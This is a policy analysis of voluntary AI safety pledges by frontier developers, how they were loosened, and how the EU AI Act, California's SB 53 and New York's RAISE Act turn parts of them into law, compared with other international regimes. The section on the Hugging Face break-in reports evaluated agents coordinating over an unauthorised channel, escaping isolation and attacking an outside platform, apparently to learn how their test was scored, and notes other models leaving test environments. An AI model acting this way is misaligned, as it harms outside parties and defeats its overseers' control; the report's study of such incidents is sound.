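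Only six of the twenty signatories had a framework that set thresholds and provided for halting both development and deployment. xAI's first version was a draft, which the company finished about three months after its own deadline.

The publication dates of the companies' safety frameworks are the best evidence that the Seoul pledge had an effect. Three companies had published frameworks before the summit, so they were promising something they already did. Seven of the other nine published theirs around the Paris deadline, and so many are unlikely to have chosen those weeks by chance. The European Union was also preparing rules for general-purpose models, which may have given some companies another reason to write a framework, but the deadline probably explains the timing.

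The eight signatories missing from METR's list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the three Chinese companies. Mistral missed a deadline set for a summit in Paris, where it is based. The Chinese companies could point to domestic safety commitments that seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, had signed in December 2024. Those commitments covered testing and transparency but did not replace the framework that Zhipu.ai had promised in Seoul.

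Counting published safety frameworks will be a weaker test of whether companies keep their pledges from now on. The EU and some American states now require large developers to have these frameworks, so a company that publishes one may be complying with the law rather than honoring its pledge.

Some companies have acted on their thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. The safeguards were a real burden, and Anthropic accepted them without proof of the danger. But its framework predates the Seoul summit, so the summit deserves little of the credit.

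In other cases, whether a company kept its promises depends on what their wording means. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the accompanying safety information about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, but the Seoul text does not say whether an experimental release counts as deployment.

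### Loosening the promise to halt

Three of the leading developers have weakened their promises to hold back, for much the same reason. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added a warning that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It argued that the measures would protect society only if all the relevant companies adopted them.

Two months later, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. METR still counted both companies as having conditions for halting.

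Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its 2023 promise to pause training, whatever its competitors did, if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Under the new policy, it would still consider delaying a model if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases.

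Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It added that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone, and that governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

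Here the companies are the players in the racing game, and their conditional promises become more fragile as the number of players grows. If each of five rivals independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back, all five will do so only 59 percent of the time. With ten rivals, the figure is 35 percent. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, did not sign in Seoul, so the condition might not be met even if every signatory complied fully.

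Still, an honest conditional promise may be more useful than an absolute one that a company would abandon under pressure. It tells governments what competitors would have to do before the company would stop. Basu (2026) points out in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since become the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. His advocacy is consistent with the company's refusal to promise to stop alone.

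### Scoring the White House pledges of 2023

The most systematic check on company promises covers an older set that the Biden administration collected. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments, including testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights, helping people recognise AI-generated content and reporting publicly on what their models could do.

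*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) splits these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. For model weights, for example, the indicators cover whether a company had cybersecurity practices to protect them, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on employee access. A company earned a point if the researchers found sufficient evidence in one of its own public documents. They ignored leaks and press reports, and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

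The companies' average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, had the six highest scores. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero in that area.

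A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company did nothing. A company might protect its model weights well but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. Another could earn the point by describing a programme that barely functions. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to disclose what they did. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some commitments suited some signatories badly, because several of these firms mostly do not develop models and so have few weights to protect.

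Even a perfect measure of compliance wouldn't show how much the pledges changed what companies did. The researchers searched for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before anyone signed. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Work like this matches the commitment on testing, but the commitment can't have caused it because the work came first.

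Companies that signed earlier also scored higher, possibly because the White House approached the leading developers first, and those companies already had the largest safety teams. To estimate the pledge's effect, researchers would need to know what each company did before it signed, and preferably what similar companies did without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report, perhaps after six months, which would help show whether they had changed anything.

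### A questionnaire for the G7

The G7 already had a reporting system of this kind. In October 2023 its governments published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, named after Hiroshima, where their leaders had met that year. The code lists eleven actions, such as testing models before release, reporting incidents and investing in security. In February 2025 the OECD opened a system for companies to report how they apply the code.

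A company fills in a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as how it identifies risks, secures its systems and labels AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers, and companies are supposed to update them. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and a large group of Japanese companies.

Companies' answers under the Hiroshima system put more information in one place, and a smaller developer can learn from what others do. But unlike a Basel review, the system stops at self-assessment, and the OECD does not audit or grade the answers. A company asked whether it tests for dangerous capabilities can describe its best project and leave out the model it released in a hurry. The answers are also hard to compare because companies write them in their own words.

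### The pledges of 2026

Companies made or endorsed three more sets of promises in 2026. At the New Delhi summit in February, international and Indian developers agreed to two frontier commitments. They would share anonymised statistics on how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills, and they would improve testing in more languages and cultural settings. Better testing might reveal weaknesses like those the government institutes had found in Malay and Kiswahili, but neither commitment covers what a company should do about a dangerous model.

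The most important set came from Washington. On 29 September, Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House also calls an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

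| Layer | Who does it | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's staff | Monitor models for dangerous capabilities and stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
| 2 | An internal team | Check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems |
| 3 | An outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the others and make sure problems get fixed |

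Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

This is stricter on outside checks than the Seoul commitments, which only required companies to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". But it contains no risk thresholds and no promise to halt. An auditor might confirm that a company's filter blocks 90 percent of dangerous requests, as the company intended, without asking whether 90 percent is enough. The company also picks the auditor, much as companies pick the firms that certify them under APEC's privacy scheme. The reports go to the company's board, and the four layers do not require the company to publish them.

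The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December, are vaguer still. In September, King Charles hosted AI leaders, including NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, at a Scottish country house. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the principles with participants in confidential talks. Under the ten principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) adds that they describe caution at the frontier as common sense.

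It isn't clear which companies have promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse, citing the BBC in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft signatories. In *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the Ditchley Foundation mentions only participants from technology companies who contributed to the text. It presents the principles as a way to ask the right questions and says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, so an outsider could hardly use them to show that a company had broken its word.

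| Pledge | Risk thresholds | What happens to a model that is too dangerous | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Each company sets its own | The company does not develop or deploy it | The company explains any outside involvement |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | Not covered | None |
| White House, September 2026 | None | The company fixes the problem | An auditor or evaluator |
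| Dumfries House, December 2026 | None | A general call for caution | A general call for accountability |

As with the summit declarations, companies made their most precise promises in Seoul. The White House accord is the partial exception, and the companies signed it after a serious failure.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

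The promise to halt was of little use here because the agents did the damage during a test, and withholding the model from customers would not have stopped them. Testing for dangerous capabilities is also one of the main things the Seoul signatories had promised to do. In OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, a model at the "High" threshold needs robust safeguards before deployment and appropriate security controls during development. The further requirement to minimise the risk of severe harm during development applies only at the higher "Critical" threshold.

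Other parts of the Seoul text did apply. OpenAI had promised to assess risks throughout a model's life and to give people clear responsibility for managing them. The New York Times reported on 29 September, the day of the White House accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the break-in. Duball adds that, according to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

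An outside auditor reporting to the board might have made the warning harder to ignore, which favours the White House accord. The part about models that hack was evidently a response to such incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models left test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed one of its own. The companies updated their promises within about ten weeks of the break-in, faster than most legislatures could have acted.

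None of the pledges set a penalty for breaking them. Lawyers brought a class action against OpenAI under California's law on computer access and fraud, and the state sued in November, alleging inadequate safeguards. Investors seem to have been forgiving. In late September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, Basu notes. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The damage to OpenAI's reputation may therefore have had some effect, though the company could also have had commercial reasons for the delay.

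### The companies' case for voluntary measures

Companies argue that they understand their models better than any regulator and can change their safeguards as soon as they learn of a new danger. Trump said after the September meeting that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because of their complexity. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological advances had made the principles in an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. If a law had prescribed the tests used in 2024, companies might have learned nothing from them about agents that cooperate to break out of an evaluation.

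Wang and colleagues criticize how the 2023 pledges worked but also see advantages in voluntary measures. Companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment and aim for more than the legal minimum. They can also follow the same practices in countries with very different legal systems. For example, companies in the United States, South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates published the Seoul frameworks without waiting for their governments to agree on a treaty.

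Developers also have a good commercial reason to prevent failures that would drive customers away. A bank that fears an AI agent will leak its records can buy from someone else. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the White House accord aimed to give customers and the American public confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend", as quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

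This argument is much weaker when outsiders are harmed. Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's evaluation and could not have protected itself by choosing a different supplier. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made a broader objection, telling NPR that the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions and that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself.

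Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start, and its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the self-regulatory measures into law. Trump, who also signed it, still opposes federal legislation.

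## Voluntary AI commitments written into law: the European Union and the American states

When six American companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, the European Union and California already had laws on many of the same subjects. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Many developers had already promised to do some of what these laws require, such as writing down how they handle severe risks, but a company that fails to do so can now be fined.

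### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act binds companies directly, without national laws to implement it. It puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the four duties. Developers must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. They must also protect the model and its hardware from attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers.

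The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these general duties into procedures. Independent experts wrote it after consulting nearly 1,000 participants, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, define risk tiers, and go ahead with a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious security breach within five.

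Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the duties in the Act either way. A signatory can show that it meets them by following the Code. A company that doesn't sign has to prove it by "alternative adequate means", and the Commission decides whether the proof is good enough. WTO members get a similar presumption of compliance when they follow an international standard.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went further than the AI Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also not on the list.

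Of the twenty companies that made the Seoul pledge, eight signed the whole Code and xAI signed part of it. Some of the other eleven may have no model in Europe that the systemic-risk duties cover. The eight include IBM and Mistral, two of the companies missing from METR's list of published frameworks. Signing the Code is also only a promise, but the Commission can investigate a signatory that breaks it if the Act covers that company's models.

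### The first months of enforcement

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

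The Commission normally starts with a request for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that a company that ignores the first request gets a second, and can then be fined for not answering. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or order specific safety measures. In September, a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

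The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office asked some leading developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

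OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Seoul pledge gave nobody the power to make the companies hand over more.

In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was still gathering information late that month.

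The Act may not cover these incidents, because they happened during testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and some lawyers argue that this excludes testing. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks that "may stem from the development" of a model. That phrase would have little purpose if the duties began only at release, though a court may disagree.

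The AI Office also has few staff. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, counted 145, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Policy groups and researchers who wrote to EU leaders in November complained that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about test results and computing power for itself.

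A large fine would also cause political problems. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Their main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that amendments would bring it close to California's law.

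| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What a large developer publishes | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
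| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A developer that discovers a model has deceived the people monitoring it, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, must tell New York within three days and California within 15. California also protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

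California defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face. The state could still argue that the agents used deception to get around OpenAI's controls. Such deception counts even without injury if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. By contrast, OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act, according to a Euractiv headline.

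The penalties are large enough to make a company publish a document, which costs little, but too small to make it hold back a model. If delaying a model by a month would cost a developer $50 million in sales, it would lose less money by paying California's maximum fine for ten violations.

### The Seoul pledge and SB 53, clause by clause

California's framework duty overlaps with nearly all of the eight Seoul promises.

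| Seoul promise | SB 53 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, during training | Describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks | The law also covers a company's internal use of its models |
| 2. Set thresholds at which risks become intolerable | Describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities | The company need not call any risk intolerable |
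| 3. Explain how it will reduce risks and secure unreleased model weights | Describe both | Little |
| 4. Explain what it will do at a threshold, and in the extreme not develop or deploy the model | Describe how it reviews risks and safeguards before deciding to deploy | No promise to halt |
| 5. Keep investing in its ability to do all this | None | Left out |
| 6. Assign responsibilities and resources | Describe its internal governance | Little |
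| 7. Publish, except for sensitive information | Publish, except for sensitive information | The law requires a description of what the company withholds and why |
| 8. Explain how outsiders are involved, if at all | Describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Little |

SB 53 also requires a company to follow its published framework and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with it. A company can still rewrite the framework, as it could under the Seoul pledge, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

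The duty to follow their frameworks gives companies a reason to promise less and to word their promises vaguely, because breaking a specific promise can now lead to a penalty. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't required in that case and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The same month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, though legal risk was not among the reasons it gave.

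The legislative record shows that SB 53 drew partly on voluntary practice. In the bill's opening findings, the legislature noted that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, so reporting had to become mandatory. The findings don't mention the Seoul pledge, and some of the wording predates it. The phrase about unreleased model weights had already appeared in the White House pledges of July 2023.

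The idea of a compulsory safety plan also predates Seoul. Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, proposed one in February 2024 in SB 1047, which would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, which SB 53 largely followed. New York's original bill had a similar ban, but the amendments removed it. Both states' laws therefore require developers to publish safety plans but not to withhold models that are too risky, although sixteen companies had promised to do both in Seoul.

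### How a technical standard becomes binding

Article 55 requires companies to test a model "in accordance with standardised protocols", so it depends on somebody writing those protocols. SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and the IEC, writes most of the international standards on AI. These standards too become binding only when policymakers refer to them in regulation (Fort, 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*).

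The AI Act gives technical standards strong legal effect. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard and, if it accepts the result, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal duties it covers. An ISO standard gets this status only if the European bodies adopt it and the Commission accepts it. California's law gives standards a weaker role, requiring developers only to describe how they take national and international standards into account.

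European standards are behind schedule. In 2023 the Commission requested standards for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the 2025 deadline, and their first draft, on quality management, didn't go out for public comment until October 2025. Legislators then postponed the high-risk rules, partly so that companies would have the standards first, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. The Commission's request didn't cover the systemic risks of frontier models. Developers can rely on the Code until a European standard for those risks exists.

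Speed is also a problem for international standards. Fort notes that committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they can start sooner. The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, so a certificate shows that a company has procedures, but not that its model is safe.

*AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) argues that laws should define acceptable conduct and standards should specify how companies prove they comply. It acknowledges that a certified model may still behave differently under new prompts or conditions. The paper proposes a machine-readable label that travels with each model. Governments could require the label when they buy AI, as the United States did with lists of the components in software. That would give companies a commercial reason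 to adopt it before any legislature made it compulsory.

### Attempts to block or delay the laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on states enforcing most of their AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

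Supporters of the ban argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in competition with China. Conflicting rules do burden companies, but *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found no federal law that applied to systems such as large language models, so blocking state laws without passing a federal one would have left mainly voluntary measures. New York also copied most of California's text, which weakens the complaint about conflicting rules, at least for frontier models.

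An amendment in force since July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules in the EU's AI law from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products. But National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on time.

Three major AI proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, and the AI policy publication Transformer described them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

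| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

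Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will expire and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves the chances of a hearing, but Trump can veto any bill Congress passes.

### Whether the pledges helped or delayed legislation

Those who see the pledges as preparation for law can point to the 2023 White House text, which says the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Voluntary frameworks also gave legislators a model and made it harder for developers to argue that a legal duty to publish one was impossible to meet. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it argued that the bill formalised what it and several rivals already did, and that without a law, competition might tempt companies to disclose less.

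The Seoul pledge can't have shaped the AI Act, because EU governments gave the Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies announced the pledge. It could have influenced only the Code, which experts began drafting that autumn. The Code's safety chapter resembles the frameworks companies were publishing, in that both include risk tiers and a condition for going ahead.

Some governments also appear to have treated voluntary codes as a substitute for law. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for developers of general-purpose models, initially without penalties, in place of binding duties. The final Act imposed binding duties but kept codes as a way to comply with them. In Britain, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, and ministers later spoke of turning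 the companies' voluntary commitments into law. More than two years after the election, Britain still has no such law.

The pledges were probably not the main obstacle in either case. France and Germany wanted to protect their own AI companies, and Britain had reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington. In the United States, opponents of state laws talked far more about China and conflicting rules than about promises companies had already made.

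California went from a vetoed bill to a signed law in a year, so the voluntary pledges can't have delayed its publication requirement for long. But neither state managed to write the promise to halt into law. The closest provision in force is the EU Code's condition for going ahead with a model, and the company itself first judges whether it has met that condition.

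## What separates the forums that changed conduct from those that did not

Within two years of the Seoul summit, California had made publishing a safety framework a legal duty, but the promise to halt remained voluntary. Governments have often done the same in older fields, adopting the part of an agreement that was easy to carry out and check without implementing the more burdensome part.

The ratings below are rough judgements because nobody has measured most of these costs. "Mixed" means that agreeing on a rule is a coordination problem but keeping to it is partly a cooperation problem. "Decisive consent" lists the parties whose refusal would leave the others able to achieve little.

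| Case | Kind of problem | Cost of complying | How visible a breach is | Cost of staying outside | Decisive consent | Years from text to national rule | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEC appliance standards | Coordination | Low | Moderate | Lost exports | Large importers | Up to 9 for ten members | Rules |
| APEC acceptance of foreign tests | Mixed | Moderate | Low | Small | Importers' regulators | 3 to 8 for five members | Mostly text |
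| Drug guidelines and factory inspections | Mixed | Moderate | High on entry | Repeated inspections | US, EU and Japanese regulators | Varied | Rules |
| OECD privacy principles | Mixed | Moderate | High for laws | Small at first | National legislatures | 8 (Australia) to 23 (Japan) | Rules |
| APEC privacy certificate | Cooperation | Moderate | Low | Almost none | Companies | No rule required | Text, and about 130 firms |
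| Common Criteria certificates | Mixed | High | Moderate | Lost government sales | Government buyers | No rule required | Conduct (testing and buying) |
| UN cyber norms | Cooperation | High | Low | None | US, Russia, China | No clear case | Text |
| US–China hacking promise | Cooperation | High | Low | Sanctions | China | No rule required | Conduct, for a while |
| Basel III, final part | Mixed | High | High | Costlier business abroad | US and EU | 5 planned, 9 or more for the slowest | Rules, late |
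| FATF recommendations | Cooperation | Moderate | High for laws, low for results | Public listing | US, EU, large banks | Over 10, then about 1 after a harsher listing | Rules |
| Wassenaar control lists | Cooperation | Lost sales | High for lists, low for licences | Small | Every member | Varied | Rules |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Cooperation | High | Low | None | US, Russia, China | None in 13 | Text |
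| AI summits' risk thresholds | Cooperation | High | Low | None | US and China | None | Text, then dropped |
| Companies publishing safety frameworks | Mixed | Low | High | Bad publicity | Leading developers | Under 2 | Conduct (publishing) |
| Companies promising to halt | Cooperation | High | Low | Bad publicity | Rival developers | None | Text, since loosened |

### Cheap to keep, or costly to stay out of

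Governments and companies usually did more than sign when complying was easy or staying outside had serious drawbacks. Otherwise, they mostly went no further than agreeing to the text. The OECD privacy principles and the Wassenaar lists fit this pattern less well, because staying outside had only minor drawbacks in either case, but many of the governments wanted such rules anyway.

Two close comparisons are better evidence than the table as a whole. Far more governments accepted foreign tests under the Common Criteria than under APEC, and the Data Privacy Framework with Europe attracted far more American companies than APEC's privacy certificate. In each pair the promises were similar, but the more successful scheme gave access to a large buyer or market.

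Soltvedt (2017), in *Soft Law, Solid Implementation*, traced what Norway did with six recommendations from a very different forum, the Arctic Council, where the eight Arctic states cooperate. Here too, it mattered most that a recommendation was neither expensive nor politically difficult, though precise wording, monitoring and the involvement of affected groups all made some difference. For example, a programme to help Arctic residents adapt to climate change was cheap and had few opponents, and Norway readily set it up. Studying a single country removes many other differences between cases, but six recommendations is a small sample.

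Excluding outsiders from a benefit can persuade them to join, but it may not keep them from cheating if breaches are hard to see. Suppose members get a benefit worth 5 that outsiders don't, and complying reduces a member's gain by 4. Joining and complying is then worth 1, so it beats staying out. A member caught breaching the rules loses the benefit and suffers a further penalty of 10. If others catch only one breach in ten, joining and cheating is worth 5 − 0.1 × 15, or 3.5. Complying is better than cheating only if the chance of getting caught is above 4/15, about 27 percent.

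A forum that benefits its members can attract them without changing what they do. The FATF's record seems to fit this pattern, since countries pass the laws that evaluators can read, while convictions and seizures lag behind.

### The hacking promise and the Basel delays

On these ratings, the 2015 promise not to steal commercial secrets should have failed. Cheating was profitable and hard to see. Yet Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency, while accusing China of breaking the promise, said that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since it was made, according to Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*

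The threat of sanctions explains part of this, because refusing risked a penalty. Private security companies also made hacking more visible. According to an article in Lawfare, the companies may have kept a few ambiguous incidents from dominating American politics by documenting the overall decline. If so, outside monitoring helped the complying side as well as the suspicious one.

But the promise's wording may also have made it easy to keep. CNAS (2018), an American think tank, found few intrusions that blatantly broke the promise, because its terms were so ambiguous. Some hackers may have changed targets. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a report by the security company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. The decline also started before the promise, so overall this is a weak counterexample.

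The Basel delays are a more serious problem for the pattern. Breaches are easy to see and countries are worse off staying outside, yet members still haven't finished a package that was due in January 2023. The new American proposal has no deadline, as Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) point out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*. It also rejects the output floor on banks' own risk models, which leaves the EU with an awkward choice about its own floor (Wilkes, 2026, *Europe's next chore*).

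In June 2026 the European Commission announced a three-year delay to its market risk rules to see what the United States and Britain would do, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026). Britain will delay its rules on banks' internal models for market risk until 2028, a year after the rest of its package, the newsletter FIN reports.

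Exclusion works on members that need access to someone else's market. Few governments would shut out American banks because the United States had not adopted an output floor. Other members could see the United States holding back, so they held back too. Being able to see what rivals do helps members keep a bargain while their rivals keep it, but it also leads them to stop when their rivals stop.

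### Whether the great powers decide everything

The political scientist Daniel Drezner would explain most of the table with the column on decisive consent. In Cato Unbound (2007), he called agreement among the great powers a "necessary and sufficient condition" for effective global governance. He defined the great powers as the governments of the largest markets, which at the time were the United States and the European Union. China's market is now large enough that its consent counts too.

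In his account, each great power compares the gain from a common rule with the cost of changing its own. Globalisation increases the gain but hardly reduces the cost, which is highest in industries that cannot easily move or adapt, such as farming. If the great powers all expect a net gain, they pick or build a forum that suits them, so the forum mostly records a bargain they have already made. For example, the United States and the EU set up ICANN, a private body, to manage internet addresses instead of leaving the job to a UN agency where other countries could obstruct them.

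If the great powers disagree, the result is either rival rules, as with genetically modified food, or what Drezner calls "sham standards". Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007) describes sham standards as rules so loose and ambiguous that they have no real effect. The UN cyber norms and the New Delhi declaration on AI are close to this.

A reply in Cato Unbound accused Drezner of badly overstating his case by dismissing companies, campaigners and smaller states. Drezner had already considered one apparent victory for campaigners, the 2001 declaration that gave poor countries more freedom to override drug patents. The United States signed trade deals with stricter patent terms after the declaration, so the example supports his argument.

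The privacy cases are harder for his theory to explain. More than 170 countries have passed data privacy laws, although the United States and Europe never agreed on what such a law should contain. Their agreement was evidently not necessary for national laws to become more alike. He could answer that the laws became more alike because of Europe's market, and that the resulting rules are still far from global.

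Agreement was not enough in banking either. The United States and the EU both accepted the final part of Basel III, then delayed implementing it. Drezner could say that American preferences had changed, which is probably true. But unless someone measures preferences separately from outcomes, the same answer could be used to defend the theory against any counterexample.

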